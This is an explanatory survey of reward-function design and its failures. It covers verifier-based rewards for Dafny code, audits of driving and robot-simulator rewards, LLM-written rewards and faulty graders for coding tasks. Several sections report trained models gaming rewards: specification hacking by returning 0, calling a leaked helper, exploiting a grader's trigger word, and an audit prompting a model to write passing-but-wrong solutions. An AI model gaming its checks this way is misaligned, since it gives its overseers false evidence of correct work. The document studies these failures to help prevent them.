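A proof checker can also be the reward itself. A program in Dafny, a language built for verification, comes with a *specification*, which consists of preconditions on its inputs and postconditions on its results. The verifier uses an SMT solver to prove that the code satisfies the specification on every permitted input. Several groups now train language models with the verifier's result as the reward. Soundness makes this reward attractive, and *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier as sound, though possibly incomplete.

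Yan and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing code, rewarding correct syntax and successful verification. The share of specifications that passed the verifier rose, but their quality fell because the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead. For a program that returns the largest item in a list, for example, "the result is in the list" is true and easy to prove, but it is also true of a program that returns the smallest item.

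The remedy was an additional reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The verifier checks that the model's precondition allows every input the reference allows, and that the model's postcondition implies the reference postcondition on those inputs. Without the check on preconditions, the model could make any program trivially correct by writing a precondition that allows no inputs. With the additional reward, quality stopped falling and the verification rate dropped slightly. On 300 harder programs assembled from several functions, the 14-billion-parameter model's specifications verified in 14.0% of cases, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

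The remedy depends on the reference specifications, which were written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The verifier had confirmed that the code satisfied them, but code can also satisfy a weak specification. If a reference omits something important, a model can omit it too and still get the full reward.

### Weak specifications that someone else wrote

Fixing the specification in advance doesn't remove the problem. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code for programming problems that came with Dafny specifications. The reward was 1.0 if the program compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. A program also got 0 if it changed the specification or used a command that switches verification off.

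The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Because of the partial credit, the peak corresponds to between 53% and 58% of programs verifying. Tan then read the outputs for the five logged problems and found what he calls *specification hacking*. One problem asked for a packing calculation, but its postcondition required only a result of at least 0, so the model's program verified by returning 0.

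In another problem, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts this as the same kind of failure, but this program, unlike the one that returns 0, gives the right answer and fails only as an exercise in writing algorithms. Five problems are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from either kind of program.

Tan next had a language model rate the 2,334 tasks in a larger collection for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of them. During training on these tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Tan concludes that the choice of training problems is part of the reward. A verifier checks the specification it receives, which may not be the one the designer intended.

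Some weak specifications are easy to find before training. Running Dafny on "return 0" with each specification would have exposed the packing problem. To find subtler gaps, a person or a model has to compare the formula with the task, but in the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues, people tended to accept flawed specifications.

### Partial credit for proofs

Tan's filtered tasks also exposed a practical difficulty. His training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when they all get the same reward, as happens when every proof fails. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* addresses this by using the verifier's list of failures. To verify a program, Dafny has to prove many separate *obligations*, for example that an array index stays in range or that a postcondition holds at the end. The reward starts from the weighted share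 of obligations that a submission meets, a number between 0 and 1. The system counts the obligations before the model begins, so adding trivial ones earns nothing. It then adds 2 points for complete verification and subtracts points for cheating:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof with the specification intact | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
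| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it was supposed to prove | −2 or less |

A 35-billion-parameter model had to write both code and proofs for held-out Dafny problems. The share of its solutions that passed verification rose from 66.1% to 93.5% during training. With a plain pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0%. The 93.5% and 71.0% figures both come from the training checkpoint that scored best on the held-out problems, so they are somewhat optimistic, but the gap between them is large.

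The audit for cheating compares the submitted specification with the original, so it stops a model from weakening the specification but not from exploiting one that was already weak. Tan's program that returns 0 would still earn a top score under this reward.

Another experiment from the same work measured success with tests rather than proofs. The model had to fix real issues in Python projects, submitting for each a patch and a separate program for the verifier that modelled the required behaviour. At best, 88.1% of these programs verified on held-out issues, while 72.5% of the patches passed the projects' own tests, which the model had not seen. The verifier never examined the patches, so a model could prove everything about its simplified program and still submit a patch that failed to fix the issue. The difference is therefore not direct evidence of weak specifications.

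## What went wrong in published hand-written reward functions?

Published reward functions rarely come with types or proofs, and few people outside the original team check them. Knox and colleagues did so for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents with reinforcement learning and studied 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. They applied eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a definite fault, but failing one of the last four is only a warning sign.

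| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward contain unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, with no safety guarantee in any of the 8 studied closely |
| Does it rank runs as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No drastic cases, one mild one |
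| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | Not counted; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | Not counted; separate penalties for collisions and repairs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | 9 of 10 did |

### Hints about how to drive

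Textbooks advise designers to reward what an agent should achieve and leave the method to the agent. Most of the driving rewards also contained hints about method. Some rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping their distance. Others penalised them for changing lanes, turning the wheel or leaving the centre of the lane. Following these hints usually goes along with good driving, but a car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential-based shaping would have left the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed this or any other guarantee.

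One of the papers, about a racing game, did report a side effect. Its cars failed to follow the best racing line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. The table lists this as the mild loophole.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that telling a hint from a goal takes judgement. They did not count two borderline papers among the 13. The reward function in one of the two rewarded cars for keeping to the right-hand lane, which some US states require by law.

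### A crash against a parked car

The second check compares a car that crashes halfway through a trip with one that stays parked. A reward can pass this check on short trips and fail it on long ones. For example, a reward might give 2 points per kilometre and subtract 100 for a collision. On a 5-kilometre trip, the crash scores 2 × 2.5 − 100 = −95 and the parked car scores 0, so the reward passes. On a trip longer than 100 kilometres, the car earns more than 100 points before it crashes, so it scores higher than the parked car and the reward fails.

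Knox and colleagues could estimate these returns for nine of the ten rewards. Five of them are:

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout in CARLA | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | about −2,342 | −31 |

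Only the last two of the nine reward functions rank the parked car above the crash. The article gives the crowd reward's crash return as −515.71, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342 at the assumed speed. Only the second value leads to the article's later results, though both values give the same ranking.

The CARLA reward in the first row gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the damage, which ranges from 0 to 1. A fiftieth of a millimetre of progress therefore offsets the maximum damage.

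Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths, and they left out discounting. One of the seven failing rewards comes from the racing game, so they caution against judging it by real-world safety standards. The danger of a wrong ranking is that an agent will accept too much risk of crashing on the way. It does not mean that the agent will aim to crash, since safe arrival scores highest under all nine rewards.

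### How much risk does a reward accept?

The third check measures that risk. Suppose a trip ends safely with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which driving scores the same on average as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(safe) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(safe) − G(crash))

With the invented penalty of 100, the 5-kilometre trip scores 10 if it ends safely and −95 if it ends in a crash, while staying parked scores 0. Driving and parking therefore score equally on average when p = 95/105, or about 0.905, which is 9.5 safe trips for every crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, that is 10 trips, or 50 kilometres. Driving scores higher on average than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 50 kilometres. For a reward this simple, dividing the penalty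 by the 2 points per kilometre gives the same distance (100/2 = 50), because the car breaks even when its points for distance equal the penalty.

The seven rewards that rank a crash above parking score driving higher than parking even if a crash is certain. The other two break even at one crash every 110 metres (the intersection reward) and one every 1.02 kilometres (the crowd reward). Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate for drunk 16–17-year-old drivers in the US. Even the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, scores driving above parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drivers. The comparison is loose because the trips in these two tasks are only about 20 and 40 metres long and the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, but only a very large error could account for a gap of that size.

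A designer might keep the penalty low on purpose, because an agent that drives badly at first could learn from a realistic penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or raising the penalty to its true value during training.

### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process started from a weighted sum and adjusted it until the agent drove well enough. Booth, Knox and colleagues examined the consequences of this method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

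The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores during training. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, was never above 0.12, so a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. A smaller test compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, agents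 were not hungry for about 232,000 of a million training steps under one algorithm, but for only 107 steps under another.

Some of this variation has a simpler explanation than overfitting to an algorithm, because most comparisons between settings changed the discount factor, which changes what the agent is maximising. However, one comparison changed only the learning rate, which does not affect the objective, and its correlation was just 0.11.

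### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 practitioners, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for the same task. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. The researchers tested this by calculating the optimal behaviour under each submitted reward and comparing its score with that of an agent rewarded simply for not being hungry. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. Only 47% passed when they were as far apart as possible, so 53% of the participants had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task.

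The main cause was that participants judged each situation on its own. In all, 83% of them set the numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. For example, one participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best and worst situations have the right values, but the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Drinking earns 0.3 on most steps. An agent that sets out for food nine steps away has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, and once thirsty, it loses 1 point per step until it gets back to the water.

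Overfitting was also common. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting, since it includes submitted rewards that did better with two of the algorithms and much worse with the third. Nearly all participants (97%) added guidance to their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it.

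### Turning comparisons into a score

Comparing a crash with a parked car tests one pair of runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to many pairs. A person ranks a set of runs, the reward function ranks the same runs by their returns, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

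(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score as long as the runs in each pair start in the same way.

Their driving example has a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing has an average reward of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the agreement score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score counts every pair equally, even though this disagreement favors risking a crash. If it were the only disagreement among 100 pairs, the score would be 0.98. For safety, a designer needs to see the list of disagreements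 as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners on the food-and-water task. Participants saw 12 runs ranked by preference and repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% with both the score and a chart of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort with the score. They took about half as long with it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include ranking the runs. The ranking came from the task's true score, so it may have been more consistent than a real expert's.

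In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners had a harder task, tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could compare the returns for 15 pairs of runs that an expert had judged, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small, and one perfect reward and four useless ones would produce the second group's average and standard error. Agents trained on the task's default reward succeeded every time, so the score helped people but didn't make them good at tuning. Those who saw it still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

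### Would static analysis have caught these faults?

Arithmetic is enough to reveal the worst faults in the driving rewards. Besides its progress and damage terms, the original CARLA reward adds a little for speed and subtracts at most 2 points each for being on the pavement and in the wrong lane. Any crash after slightly more than 4 metres of progress therefore scores higher than staying parked, at any speed and on any route. Because the reward is linear, a solver could prove this for all trips. Interval analysis would also have shown that the collision penalty is far too small, because over a 1-kilometre trip the progress term can add 1,000 points while the damage term can subtract only 0.00002.

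Designers could have checked most of these rewards with a calculator, so undecidability does not explain why the faults stayed hidden. Apparently nobody had written down that crashing must score lower than staying parked, or how many crashes per kilometre are acceptable. Knox and colleagues found no established method for evaluating such rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later found no way to validate driving rewards other than Knox and colleagues' eight checks.

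A restricted language would not have supplied the missing property either. 53% of the practitioners got the reward wrong even though it was a table of four numbers, which is about as restricted as a reward can be. The test they failed was about optimal behaviour, usually the hardest kind of question, but it was easy to answer here because the grid is small and its rules are known.

Other faults depend on facts outside the code. Dependency analysis can show that the racing reward doesn't depend on collisions, but not whether this is a fault. Another of the ten rewards also leaves them out, with good reason, because collisions appear to be impossible in its task. If a designer labels a term as shaping, a tool can check whether it has the potential-based form, but it can't determine whether an unlabelled term is a hint or a goal. The four numbers in an overfitted reward don't show which algorithm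 its author used. A parked car's return often depends on the time limit and on what ends a run, and most of the papers left out such details.

Stating the right property can also be difficult. Suppose one taxi always stops halfway to the destination, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the fraction of the route covered gives both the same average, although most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the weights by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, an invented figure, the reward would break even at one death per 11.6 million kilometres.

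The audit covers only one field, and the ten papers examined closely date from 2017 to 2020. Shaping seems to have persisted, since *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists reward terms such as bonuses for every step without a collision and penalties for jerky steering. But that list doesn't show whether newer reward functions still rank a crash above staying parked.

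The sample also favours simple rewards, because a paper is more likely to print a formula than hundreds of lines of code. But one of the ten rewards runs a motion planner to compute its value. To estimate its returns, Knox and colleagues had to assume that a moving car always matched its desired speed and that no other vehicle came within 20 metres. Questions about behaviour in traffic are harder still to answer, and according to the 2024 review, it is impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour.

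Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, applies a *model checker*, a tool that explores the possible states of a formal model, to driving tasks and their rewards before training. When a model combines discrete decisions with continuous motion, whether the car can reach a given state is undecidable (no general procedure can determine it), so Gu divides the car's actions into small discrete steps. In an earlier version of the tool, computing time grew exponentially with the length of the drive.

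Knox and colleagues also worked from papers and correspondence, so they examined formulas rather than code. Such an audit can't detect a division by zero, a counter that never resets or a reward that changes the simulation it measures, and these are the faults that program analysis can help with most.

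## What do weighted-sum reward files in robot simulators show and hide?

Knox and colleagues had to reconstruct driving rewards from papers and correspondence. Rewards for simulated robots are often easier to inspect, because the designers publish them as configuration files. Each file lists named terms, such as `torques`, and gives each term a weight, a pointer to the Python function that computes its value, and sometimes a few parameters. At every step, the software calls each function, multiplies the result by the term's weight and adds up the products.

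### Two reward files

One widely copied example is legged_gym, a program for training legged robots in simulation. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross slopes and stairs after less than 20 minutes of training. Their reward has nine terms:

| Term | What the function computes | Weight |
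|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | exp(−error²/0.25) | 1 |
| Turning speed | exp(−error²/0.25) | 0.5 |
| Vertical speed | Its square | −4 |
| Rolling and pitching | Squared rate | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | Squared accelerations plus squared speeds | −0.001 |
| Joint torques | Sum of squares | −0.00002 |
| Changes in joint targets | Sum of squares | −0.25 |
| Collisions | Their number | −0.001 |
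| Foot air time | Time in the air minus half a second, summed over the feet | 2 |

The first two terms reward the robot for following commands, using the same exponential as the walking robot's formula. Most of the others discourage rough movement. The last one encourages longer steps, which Rudin and colleagues found more attractive.

The second example comes from Isaac Lab, a newer framework for training robots in simulation. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces its reward configuration for H1, a humanoid robot. It includes these terms:

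| Name in the file | Function it points to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| `termination_penalty` | `is_terminated` | −200 |
| `track_lin_vel_xy_exp` | `track_lin_vel_xy_yaw_frame_exp` | 1.0 |
| `track_ang_vel_z_exp` | `track_ang_vel_z_world_exp` | 1.0 |
| `feet_air_time` | `feet_air_time_positive_biped` | 0.25 |

A reader can see at once which terms exist, which are penalties, and what has changed between versions. MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion* gives a similar list for a smaller four-legged robot. Its weights for vertical speed, torque and foot air time are half those of Rudin and colleagues, while the two tracking weights are the same. It also lists a penalty for tilting, but switches it off with a weight of zero.

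The H1 file inherits a general list of reward terms from another file and changes only some of them, so a reader needs both files to know the full reward. It also removes one inherited term, the penalty for vertical speed, by setting it to `None`.

### Time steps and clipping

Rudin and colleagues multiply every weight by the length of a time step. Their policy acts 50 times per second, so a step lasts 0.02 seconds. A robot that follows the speed command perfectly therefore earns 0.02 points per step from the first term, or 1 point per second. Genesis World's *Training a locomotion policy with RL* explains that the same scaling in another simulator turns the weights into rates per second, so that they do not depend on how often the controller acts.

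That is true of terms that build up over time, but not of events that happen once. Isaac Lab applies the same scaling, so at 50 steps per second the weight of −200 subtracts 4 points when a run ends in a fall, as much as 4 seconds of perfect speed tracking can earn. At 100 steps per second, a fall would subtract only 2 points, while a second of perfect tracking would still earn 1.

The comparison also depends on the discount factor, which is usually in a separate file of training settings. With a factor of 0.99 per step and 50 steps per second, perfect speed tracking is worth at most 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 points, even if it continues forever. The penalty for the fall is then twice the most that term can add.

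Many projects also replace a negative total with zero. LeggedGym-Ex, a program derived from legged_gym, does this by default, and its documentation, *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, shows it as an optional last step after the sum. According to a comment in legged_gym's code, this avoids problems with early termination. A robot that has not yet learned to walk collects many penalties. If they exceed its rewards by 0.5 points per second, a full run of 20 seconds scores −10, while falling over after one second scores −0.5. The training algorithm would then favour falling. If negative totals are replaced with zero, both runs score 0, and no run can lose points by lasting longer.

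Clipping the total at zero has the same drawback that the solver found in the walking robot's formula, where extra torque does not lower the reward once the total is negative. Clipping also makes the training log harder to interpret, because LeggedGym-Ex adds each term to its own running sum before it clips the total. The logged terms can therefore sum to −10 in a run for which the agent received 0.

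### A small weight can have a large effect

A weight shows how much a term contributes to the reward per unit of the value its function returns. The term's influence also depends on how large that value gets, and the file usually doesn't state its range.

In the ANYmal reward, the weight for vertical speed is 200,000 times the weight for torque. Suppose the robot's body moves up at 0.1 metres per second while each of its 12 joints exerts 40 newton-metres. The two penalties, in points per second, are:

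- Vertical speed: 4 × 0.1² = 0.04
- Torque: 0.00002 × 12 × 40² = 0.384

The term with the tiny weight subtracts almost ten times as much. At 80 newton-metres per joint, it would subtract about 1.54, more than the maximum combined reward from the two tracking terms.

The same arithmetic limits what a reader can learn by comparing two files. MotrixLab's torque weight is half of ANYmal's, but its robot is smaller. If its joints exert 10 newton-metres where ANYmal's exert 40, the penalty is 0.012, or one thirty-second of the ANYmal figure. Rudin and colleagues reused their reward unchanged for an older ANYmal model of similar size. They reduced the torque penalty for the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much. Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed an added reward for standing on one foot.

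A reward written for one robot does not always work on another. In *Legged robots stand still*, RainJCloude applied ANYmal's reward functions to Solo12, a small robot, which fell several times and then tended to stand still. Different ranges are one possible cause, but RainJCloude had also changed the conditions for ending a run.

Units can matter even more than ranges. MotrixLab's weight for joint acceleration is −0.00000025, while Rudin and colleagues print −0.001 for ANYmal, which is 4,000 times as large. If 12 joints each change speed by 10 radians per second within one step of 0.02 seconds, each accelerates at 500 radians per second squared, and the squares sum to 3 million. The penalty is then 0.75 with MotrixLab's weight but 3,000 with the printed ANYmal weight, which would far outweigh every other term. A likely explanation is that the ANYmal function measured the change in speed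 per step instead of per second. A weight of 0.001 would then correspond to 0.001 × 0.02² = 0.0000004 in MotrixLab's units, which is close to MotrixLab's value. A type system with units of measure would have required the designers to state which one they meant.

Terms can also overlap. A jerky step increases torque, joint acceleration and the change in joint targets, so three of the nine terms partly penalize the same movement. Knox and colleagues treat such double counting as a warning sign in driving rewards. The amount of overlap depends on how the robot moves, so a designer can measure it only from recorded runs.

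Weights may also change during training. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, which documents the reward for a humanoid robot called Asimov, lists the weight of one term as "curriculum", meaning a training schedule sets it.

An optional range field for reward terms would be an easy fix for part of this problem. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg*, the entry for each sensor reading has such a field, and the software clips the reading to that range. The entry for a reward term does not. If designers could declare a range for every term, for example that the torque penalty never exceeds 0.5, anyone could calculate each term's largest possible influence from the file alone.

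### What the functions read

An *escape hatch* is a feature of a restricted language that lets the author call unrestricted code. A list of terms and weights is a very restricted language, and the pointer to a function is its escape hatch. Isaac Lab passes the whole simulated environment to each function as its first argument, so the function can read anything in the simulation, and nothing in the file prevents it from changing what it reads.

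The declared types give little protection. Isaac Lab's type for the pointer specifies that the function returns an array of numbers, but Python does not enforce this when the program runs. In mjlab, a similar framework, the declared type is `Any`, which places no restriction on the pointer. A term in mjlab can also be an object that stores information from one step to the next, and a function to reset this information for a new run is optional. The counter in the Python reward for the walking robot, which nobody resets, could therefore appear in an mjlab file as an ordinary line with a name and a weight.

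The name of a reward term doesn't always show which function computes it. In legged_gym and its derivatives, the name determines the function, so a weight called `torques` makes the software look for `_reward_torques`. In Isaac Lab, the file sets the function separately from the name. The H1 file keeps the inherited name `track_lin_vel_xy_exp` but assigns it a function that measures speed in a different frame of reference. Someone who reads only the names and weights will miss this change, though comparing the H1 file with the one it inherits from will reveal it.

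The frame of reference used to measure speed can affect what the robot learns. *Design Notes*, from a project on robot walking, describes a policy that appeared to move forward but was turning in circles. The reward used forward speed relative to the robot's own body, and a robot walking in a circle is always moving forward by that measure. The designers then penalized rotation. A weight on "forward speed" would look the same in the file whether speed was measured relative to the robot's body or to the world.

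A function may also do more than compute its term. In legged_gym's published code, the function for foot air time also updates the timers it reads. If a designer sets its weight to zero, the software no longer calls the function and the timers stop, which could affect any other code that uses them. Skipping the call also prevents a zero-weight term that returns NaN from ruining the total, since NaN multiplied by zero is still NaN. According to *task layer*, a set of notes on mjlab's code, mjlab's reward loop also skips terms with a weight of zero.

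The files are still useful for checking despite these pointers, because most terms use short functions from a shared library. Once a reviewer has established the range and inputs of a library function, they can rely on that result in every file that points to it, provided the function and the simulator stay the same. mjlab separates functions that all tasks share from those written for a single task. A reviewer could start with the single-task functions, which fewer people have read.

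A reader could not have predicted how ANYmal walks by checking each reward term separately. None of the nine terms refers to a gait, yet Rudin and colleagues report that training always produced a trot. The trot often had defects, such as a dragging leg or a body held too high or too low, which they removed by adjusting the weights.

### Fewer weights, and limits instead of penalties

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) describes the usual method, inventing many reward terms and looking for suitable weights, as highly laborious. It proposes turning many of the penalties into *constraints*, limits that the robot should respect, and reports training several legged robots while tuning only one reward weight.

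*CaT* (2024) objects to weighted penalties for another reason. A policy trained on a weighted sum trades the terms off against each other, so it may break a limit whenever doing so earns enough reward from the other terms. In CaT, short for "Constraints as Terminations", each violation can end the run, with a probability that increases with the size of the violation. If the rest of the run is worth 10 points, a 20% chance of ending it reduces the robot's expected reward by 2 points.

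Limits are easier to read than weights. A designer can compare "at most 40 newton-metres" with the motor's data sheet, which has no figure to compare with "−0.00002 times the sum of squared torques". But CaT does not guarantee that its limit will hold, because a policy may still risk ending the run if breaking the limit earns more than 2 points. The method also relies on future rewards being positive. If they are negative, ending the run is a benefit, which is the problem designers try to avoid by clipping.

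Neither approach deals with errors in the simulator. Menlo found that changing the reward was not enough to make its walking policy work on the real robot. The policy became usable only after engineers brought the simulated motors, timing and sensor data closer to the hardware.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do some of this design work. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, puts 14 published methods into a common framework and compares six of them. Most of the resulting rewards are still weighted sums, but the weights are now constants inside Python code. Revisions mainly adjust these weights.

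One early method, Language to Rewards, works more like a configuration file. The language model only sets weights for terms that people have defined in advance. People can therefore check the terms before the model uses them, but the model cannot add new ones.

The checks on free-form code are light. In the BIRD comparison, each candidate had to parse, define a function with the expected inputs and avoid forbidden symbols. It also had to run for one step in the simulator and return finite numbers within 60 seconds. These checks concern only how the code executes, and a one-step run would not expose a counter that causes problems after a thousand steps.

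Some of the BIRD experiments added a check before training that a candidate reward gave an expert policy a higher return than a policy that acts at random. This check rejected none of about 600 candidates. It was probably too easy, since a reward can pass it and still rank the policies in between poorly.

Another possible check is to compare a candidate reward with one that people already trust. BIRD does this using *EPIC distance*, which removes any potential-based shaping and then measures how closely two rewards agree on a sample of steps. Two rewards at distance 0 have the same optimal policies, while unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods tested produced rewards about 0.2 from the benchmark's own.

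Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. Across 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Distance barely predicted which rewards trained better policies, with correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on a second set of tasks. A low distance may therefore help to show that a reward has the right general aim, but distance is a poor way to choose between candidates. A high distance does not necessarily mean the reward is faulty, because the benchmark's reward may be the worse of the two.

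HumanoidBench's rewards for humanoid walking and crawling, which the language models never saw, multiply their terms instead of adding them. The walking reward combines an upright posture, a forward speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort. A robot that scores zero on any factor gets no reward, so it cannot make up for lying down by moving fast. But a product can omit a requirement just as a sum can. None of the factors described here depends on which way the robot faces, so the scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards could score well.

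The two raters, both authors of the paper, gave the nine high-scoring learned policies at most 2 out of 5 for naturalness. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. They agreed much less about naturalness than about whether a robot had completed its task, but on HumanoidBench 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible score.

Besides finding the gaits odd, the raters thought that most of the robots were not really walking or crawling. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating for task completion was 0.10, compared with an average benchmark score of 0.33.

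A more serious case comes from Assistax, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot assists a patient. One policy trained to scratch an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The reward includes terms for contact force, so someone reading a list of its terms could easily conclude that the designers had dealt with the danger.

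## How often do test suites and answer checkers reward wrong work?

A simulated robot can influence its reward only by moving, because the reward code reads numbers from the simulator. A language model's grader reads whatever the model wrote. To grade a maths answer, it has to find the answer in free text and compare it with a reference. To grade a program, it normally runs the program, often on a machine that also holds the grader's files. Graders are therefore the most complete example of general-purpose reward code, since the model being trained writes some of the code that determines its reward.

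SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, is typical. Each task gives the model a real problem report, or issue, from an open-source Python project, and the model has to submit a change to the code, called a *patch*. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the grader runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The other already passes and should still pass afterward, which reveals damage to unrelated features. A patch earns credit only if it passes every test. A wrong patch can pass because the tests try a limited number of inputs, and a correct patch can fail if the tests check for details that aren't in the issue.

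### Errors that slow learning and errors that misdirect it

A *false positive* occurs when a grader accepts wrong work, and a *false negative* when it rejects correct work. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If accepted outputs earn 1 and all others 0, wrong outputs earn ρ⁺ on average and correct ones earn 1 − ρ⁻. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use the difference between the two:

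J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

As long as J is positive, correct work earns more reward on average than wrong work, so random errors should slow learning without misdirecting it. In one experiment from the survey, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, giving a J of 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% without errors. But a different model collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions, which the formula does not predict.

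The formula assumes that errors do not depend on what an output contains. An error is *exploitable* if the model can learn to produce whatever triggers it. In another experiment, a particular word triggered a flaw in a grader for arithmetic problems. The model trained with this grader had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Because training can make a rare trigger common, a low error rate before training is weak evidence of safety.

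Answer checkers tend to err by rejecting correct work. For example, a checker that compares text treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. One audit in the survey tested four configurations of common maths checkers on rewritten versions of correct answers, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. Language models that act as judges more often accept wrong work. On a standard set of maths problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

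### What the audits counted

Four recent audits looked for faults in the graders of coding and command-line tasks, but they counted different things. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for solutions that would pass without doing the task. The model tried once with only the information an ordinary participant gets and once when it could also see the tests. A passing solution counted as a hack only if it failed an additional test, or a corrected grader, that the benchmark's reference solution passed. Language models also judged whether each solution was wrong, and no person reviewed their verdicts.

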